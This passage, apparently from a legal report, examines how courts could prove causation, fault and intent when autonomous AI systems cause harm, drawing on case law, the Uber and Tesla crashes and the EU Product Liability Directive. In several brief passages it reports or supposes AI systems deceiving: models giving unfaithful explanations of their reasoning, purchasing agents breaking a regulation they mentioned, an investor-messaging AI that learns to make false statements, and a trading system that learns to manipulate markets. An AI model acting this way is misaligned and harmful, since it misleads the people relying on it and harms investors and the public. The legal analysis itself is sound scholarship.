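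The House of Lords considered proof of causation again in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor told Mr Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless when it was cancer. The delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. Because his chance had never been better than even, he could not prove that the delay had deprived him of a cure. The judges refused, by three votes to two, to compensate him for the lost chance. According to the law firm CMS, Baroness Hale thought that allowing such claims would make personal injury law unpredictable and complex. Lord Phillips preferred "a robust test which produces rough justice" to one that courts could not apply with confidence.

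Courts do compensate for some lost chances, such as a contestant's chance of winning a beauty contest from which the organiser wrongly excluded her. If an AI agent missed a deadline through someone's carelessness and lost a company a one-in-three chance of winning a contract, the company might recover a third of the profit, even though the cyclist whose injury had a one-in-three chance of being the firm's fault recovers nothing.

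The table shows what these rules would cost the courier firm over a million trips, if each accident cost the victim £100,000.

| | Accidents rise from 2 to 5 per 10,000 | Accidents rise from 2 to 3 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that carelessness really caused | £30 million | £10 million |
| Firm pays under the but-for test | £50 million | Nothing |
| Firm pays for increased risk, in full | £50 million | £30 million |
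| Firm pays for increased risk, in proportion | £30 million | £10 million |

A firm whose carelessness increases accidents by half pays nothing under the but-for test, however many people its robots hit. Proportional damages would make the firm pay for the harm it caused, which is the strongest argument for Herbosch's proposal to adopt them. However, the House of Lords rejected much the same rule for England in *Gregg*.

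The UKJT mainly argues that these difficulties are no worse for AI than for asbestos or medicine. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) also reports the UKJT's view that a system's autonomy often has no bearing on what caused the loss. For example, if a company loses money because its staff typed the wrong figures into an AI tool, proving the cause doesn't require knowing how the tool works.

APIL, an association of lawyers who act for injured people, was less optimistic in its response to the UKJT's draft. It warned that a law firm would probably be taking a very large risk by accepting an AI injury case, because nobody knows how courts will approach causation. Injured people would therefore struggle to find a lawyer. APIL could be right about this practical problem even if the UKJT is right about the law. The history of asbestos claims is not reassuring, because victims needed several appeals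 to the country's highest court and an Act of Parliament.

### Programs built from other programs

Curtis Karnow, a California lawyer who later became a judge, argued that the legal test of causation would not work for some software. *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) describes an imaginary air traffic control system, Alef, which draws on many programs from different suppliers that interact and change as they run. If Alef makes a fatal mistake, investigators might find that no single program malfunctioned and that an unlucky combination of programs caused the disaster. Karnow proposed a registry that would certify such programs, charge their developers a premium based on risk, and compensate victims without determining who caused the harm.

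A claimant can succeed even when the harm had many causes. If two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, both are but-for causes and the pedestrian can sue either. The doctrine of material contribution helps claimants in some cases where no single wrongdoer made the difference. Karnow's argument works best where every supplier was careful, but the claimant's main problem then is that nobody was at fault. His registry also addresses that problem, because it compensates victims without requiring fault.

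Connected agents make his example more realistic than it was in 1996. Suppose a travel agent program, an airline's pricing program and a bank's fraud checker together strand a family abroad. The family would need to find out which company should have prevented it, and each company's experts would blame the other two. Proving fault is easier when one company runs all the agents, as in California's case against OpenAI, because the court does not have to decide which agent did what.

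### Causation tests designed for people

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) makes a broader objection. American law requires a "proximate" cause, which roughly means that a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. Bathaee argues that nobody can expect an ordinary user to foresee what a black-box system will do if its own creator cannot. The rule is meant to encourage people to take precautions, but it cannot do this when they don't know what to guard against, and its limit on liability becomes arbitrary.

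His example is trading software that has caused sudden crashes in financial markets, on a scale that probably nobody could have predicted. But after the first few crashes, anybody who runs such software can foresee another, and the law does not require them to predict the exact decision that will cause it.

Bathaee has a stronger argument about claims in which the claimant must prove how the system reasoned. He imagines an investment company whose AI buys shares in a business that lied about its research. To win a fraud claim, the investor must normally show that it relied on the lie. A human fund manager could testify about this, and her emails might confirm it. Nobody can question the AI, which may have given the lie no weight at all.

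Bathaee accepts that an expert could test a saved copy of some systems by changing the inputs, though he thinks this might still not show that the lie was decisive. The same formula can help. Suppose the system buys the shares in 90 of 100 runs with the false research figures and in 40 of 100 runs with true ones. The chance that the lie made the difference is then at least (90 − 40)/90, or about 56 per cent. No court could run this experiment on a human fund manager, so a system whose reasoning nobody understands may still provide better evidence of causation than a person, provided the investor kept a copy.

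Bathaee would solve the problem with a sliding scale. If a human made the decision with an AI's help, the ordinary tests would apply. If the system acted by itself, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users had placed on it and how closely they monitored it. Much of this resembles what a court already considers when deciding whether a company was careless.

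### Harm of an unexpected kind

A claimant must show that her loss was of a foreseeable kind. In *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, tests this requirement by imagining a hybrid car that experiments with ways to save fuel. The car learns that it is most efficient when it starts the day with a full battery, so one night it runs its petrol engine in the garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the family in the house. The manufacturer's lawyers would argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm, even though everybody knows that a driverless car might crash.

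The family's relatives could rely on *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went to explore it, a lamp fell in, and an explosion burned him badly. The workers could not have expected an explosion, but they could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp. The House of Lords held that this was enough for liability, because the kind of injury was foreseeable even though the way it happened was not.

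Whether a claim succeeds can depend heavily on how a judge describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Co* (1964), workmen let a cover slip into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Somebody standing nearby might have expected a splash, but the heat caused a chemical change in the cover, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the eruption. If the judges had described the harm as burns from hot liquid, he might have won.

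In Calo's example, the manufacturer would describe the harm as poisoning by a car that started its own engine to recharge. The relatives would describe it as poisoning by an engine running in a closed garage, which is a familiar danger. People had already died from exhaust fumes after forgetting to switch off their keyless cars. The relatives' description seems better, because a careful designer would have guarded against that danger, whatever made the engine start.

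Calo's puzzle would be harder if the harm itself were new, but new kinds of physical injury are hard to imagine. If a robot enters the road for a new reason and hits a cyclist, the cyclist's broken leg is still a familiar injury. New kinds of financial loss seem more likely, as when trading agents discover a form of market manipulation that no human has tried.

### Blaming somebody who acted later

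A defendant who admits carelessness can sometimes avoid liability by blaming someone who acted afterwards. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), officers supervising young offenders on an island went to bed, and the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. The Home Office argued that the boys were responsible for their own deliberate acts. The House of Lords allowed the claim to continue because an escape by boat was what the officers should have guarded against. The UKJT's comparison between an AI system and a child leads to much the same result for a robot that leaves the pavement.

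With many autonomous systems, the later actor is a human who was supposed to supervise the system. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's operator, was in the driver's seat and had been looking down.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published a reconstruction of the crash in 2019. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her previous movements, so it failed to predict her path. It determined that a crash was imminent with 1.2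 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs. The investigators still named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, whose lawyers disputed that she had been watching a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil court decided who should pay.

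The technology in this case could be explained. The crash would probably not have happened if either Vasquez had watched the road or Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking on. Both failures meet the but-for test, which does not determine how to divide the blame between Vasquez and Uber.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury had to divide the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

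In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. That brought Tesla's total to $243 million.

The claimants argued that the car should also have had software to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator and so overrode the car's safety features. It adds that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

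The point about other cars is relevant to whether Tesla's design was defective, but it does not settle whether the defect caused the crash. To decide that, the jury had to compare the real crash with what would have happened in a Tesla with the missing features. A camera might have triggered an alarm as soon as McGee looked down. Blocking Autopilot would have helped only if he had then left the phone on the floor. Electrek reports that he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash, so the claimants could argue that he looked away from the road because he trusted it.

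Tesla's advertising encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot, which made it easier to argue that their reliance was foreseeable. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026) and thought Tesla had raised no new arguments (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The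 limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

The percentages matter more in Florida than they would in England. Under Florida law, Tesla has to pay only its own share of the compensation, so the claimants must recover the rest from McGee. An English court that found both at fault would normally let the claimants recover the full $129 million from Tesla, which could then claim a contribution from McGee. But English courts rarely award punitive damages, so the total would be smaller.

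### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that juries may treat machines differently from people, but the results conflict on whether they would be harsher or more lenient towards machines. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that leaving safety standards to juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggested federal rules instead.

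Peng Liu and Yong Du found a bias against machines in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022). Their four experiments, with 1,045 participants in total, compared crashes caused by a human driver with equivalent crashes caused by the automation. Participants judged the automation's crashes more harshly, blamed the system and its creators more, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. This was partly because the automation's crashes provoked stronger negative feelings.

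The two studies conflict over crashes involving one mistake, but *Benavides* is closer to the crashes involving two. The jury assigned a larger share of the fault to McGee than to Tesla, which fits what Awad and colleagues found, although one would also expect that result when the driver was looking for his phone at 62 mph. The $200 million in punitive damages hardly suggests that the jurors were lenient towards Tesla. They also heard evidence about how Tesla designed and advertised Autopilot, whereas the participants in these experiments read short descriptions of a crash.

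## Proof when nobody can explain the system's decision

The jury in *Benavides* could understand what had gone wrong, because the case was about a dropped phone and missing safety features. The cyclist in the delivery robot case has a harder task, because nobody can say why the driving model took the road. Defenders of existing law reply that judges have always had ways to decide cases when one side hides the facts or nobody knows them. How well these methods work depends on why the system is opaque.

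### Secrecy, expertise and black boxes

The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out in 2016 that people call a system opaque for three reasons. A company may keep the facts about it secret. The people who have to judge it may lack the training to understand it. Or it may work in a way that nobody, including its developer, can explain.

The Law Commission illustrates secrecy with *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis partly based on a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Loomis could not find out how the program had calculated his score, because the method was a trade secret. The state's highest court upheld the sentence, partly because the program used only public data and Loomis's own answers, and because the judge had also relied on other factors. Somebody at the company could presumably have explained the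 program, so a court order requiring the company to explain it would have solved the problem.

A lack of expertise can also be remedied, at a price. Bathaee notes that some models can only be described mathematically, so a judge or jury would need an expert to translate the description. He adds that in many cases even the expert would fail.

He gives two causes for this. The first is complexity. A neural network spreads each decision over many simple units, and usually no single unit contains a reason anyone could identify. The second is the number of variables. A program that guesses people's sex from their height and weight can draw a line across a chart, with men on one side and women on the other. With three measurements the line becomes a flat surface, and with a thousand nobody can picture the boundary.

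Bathaee divides systems that nobody can explain into strong and weak black boxes. Nobody can determine how a strong black box reached a decision, which information was decisive or how the factors rank in importance, even by studying its outputs afterwards. The reasoning of a weak black box is also hidden, but an expert can probe the system to rank roughly what mattered, and can then predict its decisions imprecisely. Bathaee calls both descriptions idealisations.

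Strong black boxes are probably rarer than his article suggests. An expert who has a working copy of the driving model and the robot's sensor data can change the data and see whether the robot still takes the road, which gives her some evidence of what affected the decision. A system comes closest to a strong black box when nobody can run it again, perhaps because the developer has deleted that version. The worst opacity in court may therefore often come from poor record-keeping rather than from the model's mathematics.

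Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, goes further and argues that the "black box" label is misleading. Kim holds that the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs is known and deterministic, and sees the number of people who contribute to each output as the harder problem. Kim worries that judges who see a system as autonomous and unexplainable will let off people whose conduct led to the harm. The worry is reasonable, but Kim overstates how much is known. A developer can list every number in a robot's driving model and still have no idea which of its own decisions during training made the robot drive into the road.

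### What the court has to find out

A system's opacity matters only if the court needs the hidden information. The table sorts some common legal questions by what a judge must know to answer them.

| Question | What the judge needs to know | Are the system's reasons needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the robot defective? | How safely it behaves, compared with what people are entitled to expect | No |
| Was the courier firm careless? | What the firm knew, tested and decided | No |
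| Did the firm's carelessness cause the accident? | What the robot would have done if the firm had been careful | Not if somebody can rerun the model |
| Did an investment company's AI rely on a lie? | Whether the lie changed its decision | Only to that extent |
| Did a public authority's AI consider the right facts and no others? | Which facts influenced the decision | Yes |
| Has the authority given adequate reasons for a decision? | Why the system decided as it did | Yes, if the decision depended on its output |

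The cyclist's questions are all in the first three rows. The last two rows come from public law, which governs what officials may do. The Law Commission's example is a visa for somebody's husband or wife. The official must consider whether the couple are really in a relationship and must ignore the applicant's hair colour. If a human decides, a court can ask her what she took into account. If an AI system decides, it is especially hard to show that it ignored something, since it may use one fact as a stand-in for another, such as a surname for a nationality. The UKJT's Legal Statement covers only private law, so its confidence about opacity does not extend to public law, where opacity matters most. (Laws that depend on what somebody knew or intended raise a separate problem.)

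### Disclosure and experts

In an English civil case, each side normally has to disclose documents that damage its own case or help its opponent's. These include emails, test results and computer records. Confidentiality alone is not a reason to refuse, but a judge can restrict access to trade secrets, for example by letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see them.

The cyclist would ask for the robot's test results, reports of earlier incidents, and messages about whether the robots should use roads at all. A manager's email complaining that the robots kept leaving the pavement would help her more than any account of how the driving model works, because breach depends on what the firm knew.

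Disclosure produces only documents that exist, so if nobody at either company ever understood why the robot leaves the pavement, no document will explain it. The developer may also be abroad, where an English court has less power to make it cooperate.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle. The Law Commission expects that finding out why an AI system acted as it did will usually take expensive expert evidence. If the cyclist's claim is worth £15,000, a study of the driving model could easily cost more than that. English judges can refuse expert evidence that would cost too much relative to the claim, which protects the firm from a large bill but may leave her without proof.

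### Accidents that speak for themselves

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man walking past. The court held that the man did not need to know what had happened inside the building. Barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the dealer had to offer an explanation. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It applies only when the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm and the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen when people take proper care.

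The House of Lords took a demanding view of what counts as an explanation in *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins & Sons* (1970). A lorry's brakes failed on a hill, and the lorry killed a man. Corrosion had made a hole in a brake pipe where an ordinary inspection would not have found it. The owners said the defect was hidden and that they had carried out the usual checks. They lost by three votes to two because they gave no evidence about the lorry's past, such as whether it had carried anything corrosive that called for extra checks.

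This case would help the cyclist, because the courier firm could not simply blame a hidden fault in the driving model. The firm might also have to give evidence about the robot's history, including near misses, complaints and software updates, to show that nothing should have alerted the firm to a problem.

However, the inference depends on experience, and although people know roughly how barrels behave, nobody knows how often a careful firm's robot leaves the pavement. Suppose again that careful firms' well-tested robots have 2 accidents in every 10,000 trips and careless firms' poorly tested ones have 5. If careless firms make half of all robot trips, they cause 5 of every 7 accidents, and a judge could fairly infer carelessness from an accident alone. If they make only a fifth of the trips, they cause 5 of every 13 accidents, and the inference would usually be wrong.

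The requirement of control is also hard to apply, because the courier firm decides where the robot goes while the developer's model decides how it gets there. The firm and the developer could each argue that the accident is evidence of the other's negligence. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's highest court let him use the inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had looked after him. An English judge would not have to follow that decision.

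A defendant can also defeat the inference with a plausible account that involves no carelessness. In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), a coach in Hong Kong crossed the central reservation and hit a bus. The driver said another car had cut in front of him, and the Privy Council accepted that he had reacted reasonably. It added that the burden of proof stays with the claimant throughout.

The cyclist's case is easier if she can sue the robot's manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), the handlebar of a mountain bike broke and the rider was badly hurt. The Court of Appeal held that once the judge had found that a defect made the handlebar break, the rider did not have to explain what had caused the defect. A robot is goods, like a bicycle, so she would need to show that it was unsafe but would not need to explain why.

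### Missing records

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. Nobody could value stones that the goldsmith refused to produce, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to evidence that never existed. The claim was about a crew member's hearing loss, and the shipping company should have measured the noise on board but had not. The court held that if a defendant's breach of duty makes a fact hard to prove, the judge should look at the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. According to Deka Chambers, the UKJT thinks courts could do the same where an application developer should have ensured that a system recorded certain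 inputs, or where a professional should have written down why an AI system's output was reliable.

Suppose the courier firm's robots overwrite their camera footage every evening, even though a careful firm would have kept it after a collision. A judge might then accept the cyclist's word that the pavement was clear and the robot had no good reason to leave it.

But she must first show that the firm had a duty to keep the footage, and no court has decided how much data a delivery robot should store or for how long. She also needs some evidence of her own for the judge to view benevolently, and she may remember nothing before the impact. If the courier firm lost the data, that does not count against the developer. Most importantly, *Keefe* does not help her if the companies kept everything and still cannot explain the robot's decision. The UKJT recognises this difference and looks to exceptions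 such as *Fairchild* for cases where better records would not make the system less opaque.

### Running the system again

The UKJT's proposed experiments can also help to prove fault by linking a choice someone at the company made to a decision that nobody can explain. Mills & Reeve say the experiments could include reviewing the prompts given to an AI system.

Suppose an expert replays the robot's sensor data 100 times and the robot takes the road in 90 runs. She then gives it ten more minutes to make the delivery, and it takes the road in only 15. When she restores the original deadline and removes a rubbish bin that was partly blocking the pavement, it takes the road in 88. This shows, without anyone looking inside the model, that the deadline had a large effect and the bin had almost none. The courier firm set the deadline, so the cyclist can argue that a careful firm would have allowed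 more time.

Removing one factor at a time from a simulation works less well when causes overlap. If a tight deadline and a blocked pavement would each have been enough to send the robot into the road, removing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to have mattered. The expert then has to test combinations. Ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Simulations are easy to run, but each side's expert will be tempted to report the combinations that suit her client.

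A simulation can also differ from the street in ways that affect the result. The expert needs the exact version of the model that was steering the robot, which the developer may have replaced within weeks. The cyclist's solicitor should therefore write to both companies at once and ask them to keep a copy. If they delete it after receiving the letter, the cyclist has a strong argument for the *Armory* presumption.

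### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU decided not to leave these problems to judges. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces its 1985 rules on defective products, which the UK's Consumer Protection Act was passed to implement. It applies to products that companies market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave a slightly different date, which the EU corrected in May 2026.)

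The Directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The developer of the driving model can therefore now be liable whether the robot's manufacturer installed the model or the courier firm downloaded it. The developer cannot exclude its liability to the cyclist by contract.

A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive helps her. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

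The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, she need only show that it is likely, and the court must presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

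Suppose the robot had hit the cyclist in Munich in 2027. She would argue that driving into traffic is an obvious malfunction. The developer would reply that delivery robots have to cross roads, and that this one chose a permissible route at a bad moment. If the court agreed with her, it would also presume the causal link, since a collision is the expected result when a robot wrongly enters traffic. If the court was unsure, she could rely on the rule about excessive difficulties.

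That last rule helps more in some countries than in others. A German judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a fact is true, so a rule that accepts what is merely likely makes a large difference. Irish judges, like English ones, already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the rule would add little in Ireland unless courts interpret "likely" as a lower standard than "more likely than not".

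Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls the new duty to present evidence clearly a significant change in countries where claimants have had limited access to the other side's documents. English claimants have long had broad disclosure. Part of the Directive therefore gives continental courts powers that English judges already have, which supports the argument that existing law can deal with autonomous systems in England. But English judges cannot rewrite "any goods or electricity" to include software, and they have held that the burden of proof does not shift.

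The Directive also exempts a developer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was on sale or under the developer's control. A developer might argue that no known method could have predicted what its model would do. The cyclist would answer that somebody could have discovered the defect by running the robot for long enough, without understanding how it worked.

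### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that only three had finished. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

Germany has since joined the three. Its parliament passed a new product liability law on 8 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament. An EU directive generally gives people rights against companies only through national law, so somebody hit by a robot in Vienna may have to rely on the old rules for a while. Austrian judges must, however, read those rules in line with the Directive as far as the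 wording allows.

National laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith thinks this may conflict with the Directive, because states are not supposed to make its rules stricter or looser unless it permits them to. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the Directive permits.

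### The proposal the EU withdrew

The Directive does not help the cyclist against the courier firm, which neither made the robot nor supplied its software. The European Commission's second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have covered such claims. It would have left each country to decide what counts as fault. A court could have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved that the company had broken a duty of care, that this had probably influenced the output, and that the output had harmed her. For most systems the presumption would have applied only where the judge thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

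The presumption would have helped the cyclist most where nobody had reliable accident figures. If careless testing had raised the accident rate only from 2 to 3 in 10,000, a firm with good data could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its carelessness had probably made no difference. A firm with no data could not have shown this, so it would have had to pay.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof. The new Directive covers only people, not companies, and excludes purely financial losses. A developer can escape liability by proving that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service, which may protect a company whose model causes harm during testing.

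Recent incidents have revived the argument. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that some have raised the question of who is responsible when AI agents cause harm before they are on sale. Members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring back liability rules. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the charger is a poor example because its manufacturer is already strictly liable. A better example is a landlord who uses an error-prone AI system to choose tenants, since product liability law would not apply to him.

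### Logs and written reasoning

AI agents may be easier to investigate than older models. An image classifier takes in a picture and puts out a label, with nothing readable in between. An agent usually leaves a log of its instructions, the steps it planned, the programs it used and the messages it sent. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts treat this log as the main evidence, because research into the inner workings of neural networks is not yet reliable enough for a trial.

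In Sebastian Heyneman's case, for example, his agent's log should show when the agent moved from asking for meetings in Davos to negotiating a sponsorship, and whether it ever checked with him. A court could use that sequence alone to decide who was responsible for the agreement. Ordinary software records these steps as they happen, so a judge can treat the log much like a bank's record of payments.

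Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text needs more caution. It can look like a confession. For example, the purchasing assistants that Okamoto and colleagues tested mentioned a regulation and then broke it. A court would give considerable weight to an email in which a human buyer mentioned a regulation before breaking it.

A model's explanation of its decision is itself an output of the model, and the Law Commission warns that such explanations are not necessarily reliable. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for a new question even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

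People and autonomous agents can both invent reasons for their decisions. A barrister can cross-examine a person, but an expert can test an agent more strictly. Suppose an agent that plans a robot's routes wrote "the road is quicker" before choosing the road. The expert can change this to "the pavement is quicker" and let the agent continue from there. If it still chooses the road, the original sentence probably was not the reason for its choice.

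A model's written reasoning may soon be less useful as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A judge would have no written reasoning to read in such cases, though experts could still run experiments on the model.

Logs of what an agent did should remain useful even if the agent does not write down its reasons. Companies decide whether to keep these logs, and *Keefe* gives courts a way to influence that decision. If most delivery firms keep full logs and the courier firm chose a robot that keeps none, the firm will struggle to persuade a judge that the missing evidence is nobody's fault.

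## Laws that depend on what someone knew or intended

The cyclist in the delivery robot case does not have to prove that anybody meant the robot to hit her, because a careless firm is liable in negligence whatever it intended. Many other laws have a mental element, which means that the result depends on what somebody knew, intended or risked. Most serious crimes have one, and so do some discrimination claims. Laws usually include a mental element because the same act can be innocent or dishonest. A salesman who gives an investor a wrong figure may have misread a spreadsheet, so fraud requires that he knew the figure was false or did not care whether it was true. Traders routinely cancel orders for ordinary reasons, but cancelling becomes spoofing, a form of market manipulation, when a trader never meant to complete the order and placed it only to move the price.

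An AI system's autonomy makes little difference to a person's guilt when that person wanted the result. Somebody who tells a chatbot to lie to pensioners is as guilty as if he had written to them himself. Guilt is harder to establish when nobody wanted the result. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, with nobody reading them before they go out. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's products, so it starts making false statements. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to induce people to enter certain agreements by making false statements knowingly or recklessly. The system cannot commit this crime because it is not a legal person, and no employee knew what it was writing.

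Prosecuting the company raises the same problem, because a company has no mind and a court generally has to attribute to it the state of mind of a suitable human, such as a senior manager. Since September 2025, large organisations in the UK can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, but only if someone acting for them committed the fraud.

### Bathaee's three kinds of test

Bathaee divides tests of intent into three kinds and argues that all of them fail when an AI is opaque. One kind, the effect intent test, requires the defendant to have wanted a particular result, such as a false market price. In his example, a programmer gives a trading system live prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and tells it to make a profit. The system learns to repost news stories around the time it trades and to place orders it quickly withdraws. A share it often trades then crashes within seconds,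 and the system makes money. When investors sue for manipulation, the programmer replies that he never designed the system to post anything and was surprised that it did.

Bathaee contrasts this with *United States v. Coscia* (2017), in which an appeal court upheld the first criminal conviction for spoofing with high-speed software. Michael Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy". The programs placed large orders and cancelled them within milliseconds, or as soon as somebody began to fill them. If a system works out the same tactic for itself, no programmer can testify that someone asked for it.

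Bathaee goes too far in concluding that effect intent tests will almost never lead to liability. Most American courts accept recklessness in securities fraud cases, and a jury might find it reckless to give a trading program a Twitter account. If the programmer reads the program's posts after the crash and leaves it running, he can no longer claim to be surprised by later ones.

A basis intent test examines a person's reasons. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to value houses, then sells investments backed by the mortgages, and the valuations prove too high. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it. The bank can say it sincerely trusted its system. If investors complain that the system ignored the size of the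 houses, the bank can answer that the system had those figures, and Bathaee thinks nobody could prove it gave them too little weight.

An expert with a copy of the system could do better than he expects, by changing the house size entered and checking whether the valuation changes. The rule about omitted facts also concerns what the bank did. If the bank's own tests showed that the system overvalued houses by 10 per cent and it didn't tell investors, they can cite that omission without knowing why the system made the mistake.

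A gatekeeping intent test stops a claim at the start if the plaintiff cannot show intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., failed a written test far more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results alone did not breach the Constitution, which forbids only intentional discrimination. Bathaee imagines a judge who relies on a system trained on past sentencing decisions. If earlier judges punished Black defendants more harshly, the system may repeat the pattern by using postcodes, which often correlate with race. Because the judge who follows its advice does not intend to discriminate, a court would probably dismiss a defendant's claim before any expert could examine the system.

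Bathaee's most troubling example is a discrimination claim under the US Constitution, because a claimant without proof of intent also can't get the evidence needed to prove it. This difficulty comes more from American constitutional law than from AI. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids practices that put one racial group at an unjustified disadvantage, whatever the motive. Nor was proof of intent needed in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), where the Court of Appeal held that a police force had broken its equality duty by using facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex.

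### What the programmer knew

One way to establish knowledge or intent is to look at what the people who built the system knew or intended. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) for a contract made through two computers.

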